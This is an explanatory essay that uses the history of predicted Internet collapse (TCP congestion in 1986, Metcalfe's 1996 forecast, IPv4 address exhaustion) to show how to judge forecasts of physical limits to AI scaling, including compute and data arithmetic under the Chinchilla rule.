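# Forecasting the limits to AI scaling: lessons from predictions of Internet collapse

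## What it means for a limit to hold back growth

From the 1980s on, engineers and commentators warned that the Internet would get more traffic than it could carry, run out of addresses or overload the power grid. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted that it would collapse in 1996. Some of the Internet's limits were real, but most were not, or engineers found a way around them. In the 2020s, forecasters began to give similar warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), which developers improve largely by *scaling*: building bigger models, training them on more data and using more computation. The scarce resources are now text, electricity, chips and the connections between chips. How can an outsider judge a claim that a growing technology will soon hit a physical limit?

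Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a day, its orders double every year, and its one oven can bake 400 loaves a day. Flour, staff and counter space are plentiful. *Headroom* is the ratio of a limit to present use, so the oven has a headroom of 4. When orders reach 400 loaves a day, the oven becomes the *binding limit*, the one input whose shortage sets the pace of growth at a given time. More of any other input, such as flour, would not increase sales.

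The baker can order a second oven. If it takes six months to arrive and install, that is the *lead time*, the time from the decision to add supply until the new supply is ready for use. Meanwhile, the baker might make flatbreads on a griddle. This is *substitution*, replacing a scarce input with another input or a different design. Or the baker might stop baking cakes and use those oven hours for bread, which is *reallocation*, moving existing supply from other uses to the growing one. Reallocation is often the fastest remedy, but it runs out once all the oven hours go to bread.

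Even if everyone agrees that the oven will be full in two years, several things could happen to bread sales, and predictions are often vague about which. The baker might cram in so many trays that nothing bakes through, and end up selling fewer loaves than before. This would be a *collapse*, meaning a fall in the service delivered. A shortage causes a collapse only if overload destroys output. Otherwise, sales might level off at 400 and rise only as new ovens arrive, which is slower growth. The baker might also rent a competitor's oven at night for twice the cost, so that sales keep doubling but each loaf gets more expensive. Or the griddle might work so well that the oven's capacity no longer matters, even though it hasn't changed.

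People who talk about growth "hitting a wall" can mean almost any of these outcomes. A forecaster who predicts only that the oven will be full in two years can claim to have been right whichever one happens, even if customers notice nothing.

### How long until the limit

The date itself is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let use multiply by a constant factor g every year while the limit stays put. After t years use has grown by a factor of g^t, and it meets the limit when g^t equals the headroom. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

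t = ln(headroom) / ln(annual growth factor)

For the bakery that is ln 4 / ln 2, or two years.

A large error about the limit can change the forecast date by only a few years, because the date depends on the logarithm of the headroom. If the true limit is ten times what the forecaster thought, growth reaches it ln 10 / ln g years later than forecast, whatever the original headroom. At 1.5x annual growth, that delay is 5.7 years. It is 1.7 years at 4x, the annual growth that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found in 2024 for the computation behind leading AI models.

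| Annual growth | Shift in the date from a tenfold error about the limit | Headroom at which a two-year project must start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5.7 years | 2.25 |
| 2x | 3.3 years | 4 |
| 4x | 1.7 years | 16 |

The physicist Al Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), made the same point with bacteria that double every minute and fill their bottle at noon. Five minutes before noon, the bottle is still 97% empty. If the bacteria find three more bottles, quadrupling their space, they gain two minutes.

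Fast growth makes forecast dates less sensitive to errors about the limit, but it also leaves less time to respond, as the last column of the table shows. If new supply takes two years to build, work has to start while headroom is still g^2. At 1.5x growth, the builder can wait until nearly half of the existing supply is in use. At 4x, the builder has to start when one sixteenth is in use, at which point most people would dismiss a warning. Two years is realistic for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a data centre drawing a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about that long to build.

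Two complications matter in practice. The formula suits a limit on a rate, such as loaves per day, whereas some limits are fixed stocks that use eats into. For those Bartlett gives

T = (1/k) ln(kR/r + 1)

where R is the stock, r is present yearly use and k is the growth rate, the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. A stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts 6.1 years if use doubles annually. One ten times as large lasts 9.4. The gap is again about 3.3 years, so the table remains a fair guide.

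The other complication is more serious: both formulas assume a fixed limit, but supply usually grows. If it grows by a factor s each year, the relevant growth factor is g/s. If the bakery's oven capacity grows 1.5x a year while orders double, its headroom of 4 lasts 4.8 years instead of two, and a tenfold error about the limit now moves the date by eight years. Dates are therefore robust only when demand grows much faster than supply. A forecaster who compares growing demand with a fixed supply figure will get a date that is both too early and too precise.

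### Counting computation

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A *training run* is the computation that produces the model by adjusting its parameters, and *inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. As of mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak on 16-bit numbers, so it would need about 16,000 years at that speed to do the same run.

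Since data centres use different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts their capacity into *H100-equivalents*. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, so two sites with the same count can differ considerably in memory or in how fast their chips exchange data.

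The size of a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading models' training runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. If the trend continues, runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so growth could slow once runs stop getting longer. But developers could keep it going, at a higher cost, by using more chips for each run. So even if the limit is real and its estimated date is roughly right, that doesn't settle whether growth will slow.

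Computing capacity is also being reallocated. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since expanded faster than the world total. A share of one quarter can double only twice before it reaches the whole, and Epoch AI points out that the companies' growth will depend more directly on chip production once they hold a much larger share.

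### How much computation a stock of text supports

The size of a training run follows from two numbers, the model's parameters N and the training tokens D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the approximation that the field still uses for the computation C:

C ≈ 6ND

To make a prediction about one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, while inference needs only the prediction step, about 2N FLOP per token. The training formula closely matches estimates for real runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens,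 so 6ND is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists.

A developer with a fixed budget C still has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments to the model are as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, which Hoffmann and colleagues believed contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster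 than the amount of data.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their answer by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became known as the Chinchilla rule.

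*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of training data to model size stays nearly constant across compute budgets because increasing either one reduces loss, the measure of a model's prediction error, at a similar rate. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), treats the number 20 as a calibration against real training runs, and it has no deeper derivation.

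Under the rule, N = D/20, so C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D^2, and doubling the data supports four times the compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' recipe, the same doubling would have supported about 13 times the compute. The room for growth before text ran out shrank between 2020 and 2022, even though no text had been lost, because researchers had changed their minds about the best way to use it.

The table above is also less reassuring for limits on text, because the computation in the largest run that the text can support grows with the square of the supply. A forecaster who misjudges the supply by a factor of ten therefore misjudges that run by a factor of 100. If computation grows 4x a year, this moves the date by 3.3 years, twice the shift from a tenfold error in a limit that acts on computation directly.

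Nor does a shortage of data stop progress at a stroke. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled loss as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

By van Duijn and colleagues' fitted values, Chinchilla's loss is the sum of an irreducible 1.69, about 0.08 from the model's finite size, and about 0.16 from its finite training data. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would remove only the 0.08. Adding parameters would still help, but by less and less, so limited data holds back improvement gradually.

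Developers now train models on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that the rule recommends. The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which matters if you expect millions of users. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, which is why Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) optimised training and inference together for models that try each problem many times, and found that the best ratio lies far above 20. They fitted their curves to models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the exact optimum for a large model is uncertain. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models available for download had trained on about 20 times as much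 data per parameter as the rule recommends.

A current example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, trained on 33 trillion tokens. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion of them for each token, and since idle parameters cost no arithmetic, 49 billion is the N that belongs in 6ND. The run therefore took about 10^25 FLOP, at some 670 tokens per parameter. (Divide by all 1.6 trillion parameters and the ratio is 21, which looks like obedience to the old rule and is probably a coincidence.)

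The Chinchilla rule is still a yardstick because developers choose a high ratio of tokens to parameters and can reverse that choice. A company short of text could train a larger model on the same tokens and accept a higher inference bill, which is another case of substitution. At 20 tokens per parameter, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would support a training run of about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 34 times the compute of its actual run.

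## Congestion: the collapse of 1986 and the one predicted for 1996

In October 1986, nine years before Metcalfe's forecast, the Internet collapsed in the strict sense that it delivered less data than it had previously. An engineer had described the cause in print almost three years before the collapse.

The Internet carries data in *packets*, short blocks that travel separately. Machines at the junctions between networks, which engineers then called gateways and now call routers, pass each packet on towards its destination. If packets arrive faster than the outgoing line can take them, the gateway holds the excess in a queue in its memory. Once the memory is full, the gateway drops any further packets that arrive. The sending computer has to detect the loss. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the rules that most Internet programs use to exchange data reliably, the receiving computer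 acknowledges what it gets. If no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again.

Resending an unacknowledged packet works well if the packet is lost, but senders also resend packets that are merely late. Suppose a line carries 100 packets a second, and senders wait two seconds for an acknowledgement. A burst of traffic builds up a queue of 300 packets, so a new packet takes three seconds to get through. After two seconds its sender sends a copy, even though the original is still in the queue. When everyone does this, as much as half of what the line carries is duplicates, and useful delivery falls from 100 packets a second towards 50. The copies also lengthen the queue. When it reaches 500 packets, the wait is five seconds, so each sender has time to send two copies, and useful delivery falls towards 33 packets a second even though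 the line still carries 100.

*Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) named this *congestion collapse*. John Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, which together with its parent company ran the only private long-distance network using the Internet's protocols. The network linked sites in Michigan, California and England over lines with speeds from 1,200 to 10 million bits per second, and Ford couldn't afford much spare capacity. Nagle's team therefore ran into problems that the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, had so far avoided because it had spare capacity.

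Nagle warned that a sudden load, such as a large file transfer, could make delays rise faster than senders updated their estimates of them. Once the delay exceeded the longest time that senders would wait, they would flood the network with copies of their packets. He also said that this condition was stable, because his team had pushed Ford's network into it on purpose and watched it stay there. Extra memory in the gateways would postpone a collapse but make it worse when it came, because a longer queue leaves time for more copies (as with the 500 packets above). Apart from one type of warning message, the ARPANET had no fundamental protection once its gateways began dropping packets.

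This kind of failure still happens. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, left the system that manages its servers unable to reach a database it needed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), engineers had fixed the original fault by 2:25 a.m. But the management system now had so many servers to re-register that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The system was still stuck at 4:14, when engineers throttled the incoming work and began restarting machines to clear the queues.

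*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that in 1986 congestion on the Internet cut throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters that used to take half a second now took almost seven minutes. *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a later history by ESnet, the US Energy Department's research network, gives the lower figure as 320 bits per second, which would still be a hundredfold drop. Since 320 bits is 40 bytes, somebody may have confused bits with bytes. According to ESnet, many people were saying at the time that the Internet couldn't scale.

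### Teaching computers to slow down

Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, and Mike Karels, of the university's Unix group, spent six months working out what had gone wrong. They concluded that a connection running steadily should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left, a principle they called conservation of packets. If every sender obeyed it, queues couldn't grow without limit. The existing software broke the principle in several places, which they found and fixed.

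One was the start of a transfer, when a computer on a fast local network would send its whole allowance of packets at once. The first gateway on the way to the ARPANET could receive a burst of eight packets at 200 times the speed of the line ahead. With Jacobson's *slow start*, a sender begins with one packet in transit and raises its limit by one for every acknowledgement. The limit therefore doubles with each round trip, reaching 32 packets after five. In a trial on one link, a transfer without slow start used 35% of the available capacity and wasted the rest on resending, with some of the data sent five times. With slow start, the same computers did not have to resend anything.

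The timers were also wrong. If ρ is the share of capacity in use, queueing theory says that the round-trip time and its variation both grow roughly as

1 / (1 − ρ)

At 30% load this is 1.4, and at 75% it is 4. Jacobson calculated that at 75% load, round-trip times on the same path could differ by a factor of sixteen. The TCP specification suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet, which could adapt to loads of at most 30%. At higher loads, senders responded to extra traffic by resending packets that were only late, which Jacobson compared to "pouring gasoline on a fire". A network at 30% load has a headroom of more than 3, so a forecaster who compared traffic with line capacity would have seen no cause for concern. The new timers tracked the variation in delay as well as the average, and they multiplied the wait after every failed attempt.

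Finally, senders had to learn how much the path could carry, and nobody was going to tell them. Jacobson's answer was to treat a lost packet as the signal. On most paths damage in transit destroyed fewer than 1% of packets, so a loss almost always meant a full queue somewhere. If W is the number of packets that a sender allows itself in transit, the rule is

after a loss: W → W/2

otherwise, once per round trip: W → W + 1

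The rule deliberately lowers the limit faster than it raises it. Queues in a congested network grow exponentially, so senders have to cut back at least as fast. A network is also easy to overload and slow to drain, so the limit rises by only one packet at a time. In practice, a sender drops to a single packet after a loss, uses slow start to climb to half its old limit, and then begins the slower increase. The rule and slow start each take three lines of code.

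Nagle was right about the danger of congestion collapse but at least partly wrong about how to prevent it. His gateways sent warning messages when their queues were about half full, and he thought that controlling congestion by discarding packets was wasteful and might itself lead to collapse. Jacobson's scheme relies on discarded packets, and its great practical advantage was that every gateway already discarded them.

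Jacobson tested the repair by having four computers send a megabyte each over one shared link, under conditions chosen to provoke congestion. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and useful data filled the link, raising the rate of delivery by a third.

The repair required new software on the connected computers but no new cable. In a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) put much of the blame on how programmers had implemented the protocols, rather than on the protocols themselves. Jacobson described slow start to other Internet engineers in February 1987, four months after the first collapse. That is about as short as lead times get, although each computer still needed the new code.

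The repair didn't add any capacity either. The four computers still shared one link, and a fifth would have slowed them all down. But an overloaded network now became slow instead of useless, and its owners could then decide whether faster lines were worth the money. The repair also couldn't force anyone to limit their traffic. Jacobson acknowledged that only the gateways could ensure fair shares, and he regarded that as the next big step.

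### Ten ways to collapse by December

By late 1995 the repair was seven years old and the Web was bringing in millions of new users. On 4 December Metcalfe, by then a columnist for the trade weekly *InfoWorld*, wrote that the Internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University, which keeps a database of early predictions about the Internet, counts eleven reasons for the collapse in the column. The consultant Kent England counted ten when he graded the column in April 1997 on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, a forum for the engineers who run the networks (NANOG, 1997). The table uses England's list and grades.

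| Cause | What Metcalfe expected in 1996 | Physical? | England's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Overloads that TCP handles badly, and flat fees that can't pay for new lines | Yes, combined with pricing | Partial credit, for the pricing |
| Video | The network fails to carry video, or loses momentum for lack of it | Partly | Wrong |
| Monopolies | Local telephone companies don't upgrade access beyond 28.8 kbit/s | Partly: slow lines, blamed on weak incentives | Right |
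| Money | Investors notice their losses and stop paying | No | Right |
| Digital money | Fees of 50 cents or more per payment stifle commerce | No | Right |
| Measurement | Advertisers can't count readers, and users return to television | No | Right |
| Security | Break-ins drive companies behind firewalls | No | Wrong |
| Compatibility | Fights over standards split the Web | No | Wrong |
| Privacy | Publicised violations cause a backlash | No | Wrong |
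| Pornography | Unclear, even to England | No | Wrong |

England marked Metcalfe's predictions generously, giving full credit for the one about measurement even though he remarked that television seemed to be moving towards the Internet, not the other way round. Even so, the predictions Metcalfe got right were mostly about business, and none of the problems they described brought the network down.

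Only the capacity argument is directly about a physical limit. Its claim that TCP copes badly with overload had been much truer in 1986. Video was arguably a better reason to worry, since programs that bypass TCP don't have to slow down when the network is full. Nagle had noticed this problem in 1984 but didn't address it because such programs produced little traffic. Metcalfe didn't make this argument in his column.

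The causes also conflict with each other. An overload requires users to keep coming, but several of the other causes involve investors, companies or readers leaving, which would relieve the overload. Metcalfe noticed this himself, writing, according to Elon University, that flat fees couldn't finance the capacity for continued growth, "if there were any, but there won't be, so no problem."

Nagle had described what would set off a collapse, what it would look like (full queues, duplicate packets, busy lines delivering very little), and which obvious remedy would fail. He gave no date, but anyone with a heavily loaded network could check his claims. Metcalfe's forecast was harder to test, even though he gave a date. If a huge outage had struck in 1996, almost any item on his list could have explained it, and ruling out one item would have left nine others. The column also never defined a collapse,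 as England pointed out.

Metcalfe's argument about flat fees was tested in late 1996, when America Online (AOL), then the largest online service, began charging $19.95 a month for unlimited use. The Spokesman-Review reported that the average customer's time online doubled between September and January, half a million people joined in December alone, and many subscribers couldn't get through. AOL agreed to refunds with 36 states, and the Washington State Attorney General's Office (1997) announced that the company would also stop advertising during February. Metcalfe was right that a flat fee does nothing to restrain demand, but wrong, at least in this case, that a company charging one couldn't expand, since AOL had already committed $350 million to enlarging its network. Adding capacity took months, and AOL expected the shortage to last until May, but it affected only AOL's subscribers.

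### Counting lost hours

In May 1996 Metcalfe named July as the most likely month for the collapse, because of the Olympic Games, according to a magazine summary in NANOG's *Metcalfe strikes again!* (1996). In July, in *InfoWorld Column on Netcom-Cisco Ampersand Collapse* (1996), he proposed to call an Internet outage a collapse if it cut off at least 50,000 people for an hour, the threshold at which American telephone companies had to report a failure. He measured a collapse by multiplying the number of people cut off by the hours it lasted, so the smallest was a "50 kilolapse".

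By this standard the prediction had already come true. In June the provider Netcom had lost service for 13 hours. With 400,000 customers, that amounted to 5.2 million lost user-hours, or 104 times the threshold. An engineer had caused the outage by mistakenly typing an ampersand into a router. Network operators were unimpressed. Bilse (1996), in *My InfoWorld Column About NANOG*, calculated that Netcom's customers were about 0.67% of an estimated 60 million Internet users and concluded, "I say, some collapse." Metcalfe conceded that the critics had a point and wrote that there might eventually be some "gigalapses".

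The test then became whether there had been a gigalapse, which Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, defined as a single outage with a billion lost user-hours. He reported that none had occurred in 1996. The largest outage he had counted was AOL's in August, at 118 million user-hours. That is close to the 114 million implied by CBS News' *The day America Online went offline in 1996*, which reports that 6 million people lost service for 19 hours.

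AOL's outage was therefore about 2,400 times the size of a collapse as Metcalfe defined it in July 1996, but only 12% of one as he defined it the following April. Forecasters who change their standards usually make them easier to meet. To his credit, Metcalfe instead raised his threshold by a factor of 20,000, but that made it close to impossible to reach. With 60 million users, a gigalapse would have required the entire Internet to go down for almost 17 hours. But a fixed number of user-hours gets easier to reach as the Internet grows. With a billion users, a one-hour outage of the whole Internet would be enough. England foresaw this and told Metcalfe not to claim vindication when it happened, because only the growth of the Internet would ever make the prediction come true.

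The causes of the outages matter more than their size. Metcalfe told Garfinkel (1997) that lack of capacity would be the main cause of the coming collapses. But neither Netcom nor AOL had run out of capacity, and Garfinkel attributed both failures to mistakes in configuring routers. Rapid growth probably did make outages more likely, through haste. AOL had gone from under 1 million subscribers to 6 million in two years, and the Los Angeles Times article *AOL Outage May Prompt Creation of Backup Systems* traced its failure to an error during the kind of risky upgrade that such growth makes frequent. Comparing traffic with line capacity would not have predicted when these outages would happen.

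Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. He announced in *InfoWorld* that he would first argue that he shouldn't have to. At a Web conference in California in April 1997, he offered to eat a cake decorated to look like the column instead, and the audience booed. According to The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015), he then tore up the page, put it in a blender with some water and swallowed the result. He later called it his best publicity stunt.

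Metcalfe only half retracted his prediction. He wrote to the network operators afterwards, "I was wrong", but also "we were lucky" and "I stand by my story". His story was that the Internet had bogged down, had suffered large outages and needed its providers to cooperate more. Most of his critics would have agreed with that, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in his column and could hardly have been wrong.

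### Can a network of networks collapse?

The most persistent reply came from Scott Bradner of Harvard, who wrote a column for the rival weekly *Network World*. In June 1996 he complained that there were almost as many reasons given for the Internet's coming death as people predicting it. *A lively death indeed* (Bradner, 1996) used the telephone company MCI as an example of what happens instead. MCI built its main network for the traffic it expected, but traffic grew much faster. Parts of the network filled up and lost packets, so MCI made a new projection and built a bigger network. A forecast that assumes a fixed limit leaves out this growth in supply, although service was bad for a period because MCI expanded late.

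Bradner's main objection in *It can't be dead, it hurts too much* (1996) was that "the Internet" is a collection of networks under separate management, so there is no single thing to collapse. He reported seeing some providers lose as many as 95% of the packets sent through them, but called this "a bad component not a collapsed system". His remedy was to switch to a better provider, as he had once changed telephone companies.

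This is a strong argument against a total blackout, and events supported it, since Netcom's bad routing data stayed inside Netcom. But separate ownership doesn't protect against a fault that all the parts share. In 1986 the networks already had many owners, and they suffered together because their computers ran similar software. Bradner did consider such shared faults in *The Net through doom colored glasses* (1996), but judged a systemic collapse improbable because the Internet had become too diverse.

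He also pointed out that on an average day more than 30,000 Americans were without telephone service, for an average of five hours each. He meant this to put Internet outages in proportion, but the comparison partly favours Metcalfe, because the telephone outages come to about 55 million lost user-hours a year, less than half of what AOL lost on one Wednesday.

In July 1996, *InfoWorld* ran a front-page article by Daniel Dern, the founding editor of *Internet World*, on whether the Internet was collapsing, with a rebuttal by Metcalfe in the same issue. Dern answered in August with a parody in which the Internet, interviewed in a hotel suite, worries that Metcalfe is overloading. Metcalfe's appearances are growing at 15% a month, and on that trend he will speak at every American trade show and 29% of scout troop meetings by mid-2002. (Growth at that rate for six years would multiply his engagements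 by more than 20,000.) The parody mocks extending a growth curve without asking what would fail first. It also mocks Bradner's side by having Metcalfe's defenders protest that he consists of many organs, and that it is unfair to call the whole man overloaded when only one of them may be. Ferguson (1999) reposted the piece to the operators' list with a reminder that the Internet was still there.

By January 1997, two weeks after Metcalfe's deadline had passed, Bradner had wavered. In Network World's *Was Bob a year too early?* (1997), he asked whether the crunch might be coming after all. He wrote that traffic was growing at an astonishing rate, that he doubted the very fast routers it would need would be available, and that there was a worsening shortage of fibre in the ground and under the sea. His forecast was better than Metcalfe's in one respect, because he named the inputs that would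 run short. But he gave no figures for how much fibre was left, how fast demand was using it up or how long it would take to lay more. Within a few years carriers had laid so much that there was a glut. Bradner was still worried in November 2000, when he told The Harvard Crimson (2000) that no project then under way could guarantee that the Internet would be running in two years.

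## Running out of Internet addresses and routing memory

IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that networks have used since the early 1980s, identifies each packet's destination with a 32-bit number. This allows only 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion. Carriers can lay more fibre when they run short, but nobody can add IPv4 addresses, so the supply is fixed, like the supply of human-written text that AI models learn from. The addresses ran out at about the time forecasters had come to expect, and the Internet kept growing.

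Early administrators made the stock smaller than it looked, because they handed out addresses in blocks of only three sizes:

| Class | Number of blocks | Addresses in each | Share of all addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 16.8 million | 50% |
| B | 16,384 | 65,536 | 25% |
| C | 2.1 million | 256 | 12.5% |

They kept the last eighth for special purposes. An organisation with 2,000 computers was too big for a class C block, so it received a class B block and left 97% of its addresses unused.

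### The middle size runs short

*When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?* (Partridge, 2019) traces the first warning to April 1989, when Mike St Johns told a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the Internet's technical standards, that addresses would run out by 2000. In August 1990 Frank Solensky looked at each class of address separately and projected that the mid-sized blocks, class B, would be gone by March 1994. The total supply of addresses would last much longer, but an organisation that needed a mid-sized block couldn't use the rest. Partridge considers Solensky's talk the more important one, because it turned a problem ten years away into an immediate one.

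Organisations then held 2,533 of the 16,384 class B blocks, a headroom of 6.5, so Solensky's date implies growth of about 1.7x a year. Over the next ten months the number more than doubled, to 5,654, and Solensky and Kastenholz (1991) brought the date forward to October 1992. (They gave the growth rate as 123% a year, but that was the growth over ten months. The annual rate would be 162%, and the blocks would have run out in July 1992.) By March 1992 their figure for annual growth had fallen to 73.7%, and their revised draft, in the IETF archive, put the date at March 1993. They knew that an S-shaped curve would be more realistic than an exponential one, but argued that nobody could fit one until growth had clearly started to level off.

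None of these predictions came true, because the IETF abolished the classes. Under Classless Inter-Domain Routing (CIDR), which it adopted in 1993, the number of addresses in a block can be any power of two. The organisation with 2,000 computers could now get 2,048 addresses, a thirty-second of a class B block. According to Huston (2008), in *The Changing Foundation of the Internet*, most of the network switched to CIDR in a little under two years, and the IETF declared the switch complete in June 1996. CIDR stopped most of the waste, though it added no addresses. In July 1997, a member of a mailing list recalled that Solensky now expected blocks to last until about 2015. Bush (1997), in *Forcible reclamation?*, replied that the forecasts from before CIDR "showed us already having run out now".

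### Forecasting the last address

Once the class B problem had been dealt with, forecasters could concentrate on the total supply of addresses. The IETF set up a working group under Solensky and Tony Li to estimate how long it would last (IETF, *Address Lifetime Expectations (ale)*). The group soon found that S-curve forecasts were fragile. In March 1994 administrators gave out an unusually large number of class C blocks. *Minutes of the Address Lifetime Expectations Working Group (ALE)* (Solensky, 1994) reports that this moved the projected exhaustion date several years earlier on the S-curve but hardly changed it on a straight line. Fitting an S-curve means estimating where growth will stop from a slight bend in the data, and one busy month can straighten that bend.

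Later accounts disagree about what forecasters of that period predicted. *IPv4 Address Lifetime Expectancy* (2004) gives the IETF's prediction as "around 2008 - 2011", while BGPexpert gives projections of 2005. Either date would be impressive for a forecast made more than ten years ahead, but some of the accuracy was probably luck, because nobody yet knew how much CIDR would save.

Geoff Huston, the chief scientist at APNIC, which distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, made a much worse forecast in 2003 with more data. He assumed that networks would use addresses at a constant rate of 3.75 blocks a year, each the size of an old class A block. At that rate, the registries would have had addresses until 2037, Huston recalled in *IPv4 Address Lifetime Expectancy Revisited* (2005). BGPexpert reports that the forecast shocked the audience and that it was based on only three years of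 routing data, a period that included the end of the dot-com bubble. By 2008 Huston expected networks to use 15 blocks a year, four times his earlier rate.

Huston's 2008 forecast was very accurate. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) held the central pool of addresses and passed large blocks to five regional registries. It had 39 blocks left that August, which would last 2.6 years at 15 a year. Huston's model also accounted for rising demand and how the registries requested blocks. It predicted that the central pool would be empty in February 2011, and he gave a range from July 2009 to July 2011. The pool emptied in early 2011, according to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026). Three of the five regional registries had exhausted their general pools by September 2014, and all five had effectively done so by the end of 2021.

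Huston had several advantages in 2008 that most forecasters of limits lack. The supply was fixed and known exactly, the registries recorded every block they gave out, and he was looking less than three years ahead. He also listed what could make the forecast wrong, such as a last-minute rush or a change in the registries' rules. The most worrying was that 107 of some 10,400 recent transactions accounted for half of the addresses handed out, so a few large recipients could have changed the date when addresses ran out.

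Finding more addresses would have made little difference. IANA still has 268 million reserved for future use, and engineers have repeatedly proposed releasing them. But existing computers and routers would have needed changes to use them. Like Bartlett's extra bottles, these addresses would have delayed exhaustion only briefly, by about a year at the rate Huston expected for 2009.

### Sharing and selling

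An empty pool of addresses stops growth only if each new device needs its own public address. By 2011 most didn't, because of *network address translation* (NAT). A home router gives each device a private address, and other households can use the same ones. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, adds a port number (a 16-bit label for the connection), and records which device the port belongs to. When the reply arrives at that port, the router passes it to the laptop.

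A household rarely needs all 65,536 port numbers, so an Internet provider can add a second layer of translation and share one public address among many households. Huston allowed 500 ports for a busy customer, which gives about 100 customers per address. Because customers are not all busy at once, he put the practical maximum at perhaps 200 to 300.

According to APNIC, some 30 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion addresses by January 2026. The Internet's fastest recorded growth came between 2014 and 2016, after the central pool of addresses had run out. This growth hardly shows in the address statistics because mobile companies put their new customers behind shared addresses. The number of addresses that registries had allocated rose by only 9% from the end of 2011 to the end of 2025.

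Companies that still needed addresses of their own could buy them. The registries began recording transfers between holders, and 33 million addresses were transferred this way in 2025. A broker's records show a price of just under $10 per address before 2016, $20 to $25 in early 2020, and $45 to $60 at the end of 2021. The price then fell. In January 2026 the average was about $22, and one large block sold for $9 per address.

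The number of addresses barely changed during this boom and slump. Amazon, the largest buyer, had been stocking up for its cloud customers, and once it and the other big data-centre companies had enough, demand from the remaining buyers was too low to keep the price up. The cost of substitutes, such as sharing addresses, also limits what buyers will pay. At $22 per address, a provider with a million customers would spend $22 million to give each customer their own, but $220,000 plus the cost of translation equipment if 100 customers shared each one. A forecast of a tightening shortage based on 2021 prices would have been wrong within a year.

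It's less clear that the market brought idle addresses into use. The share of allocated addresses that no network advertises to the rest of the Internet has fallen from 38% in 2003 to 16%. But much of the recent fall came from two holders, the US Department of Defense and Amazon, which started advertising huge blocks in 2021 and 2024. APNIC concludes that the market has not been effective at getting unused addresses into use.

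### Why the replacement came late

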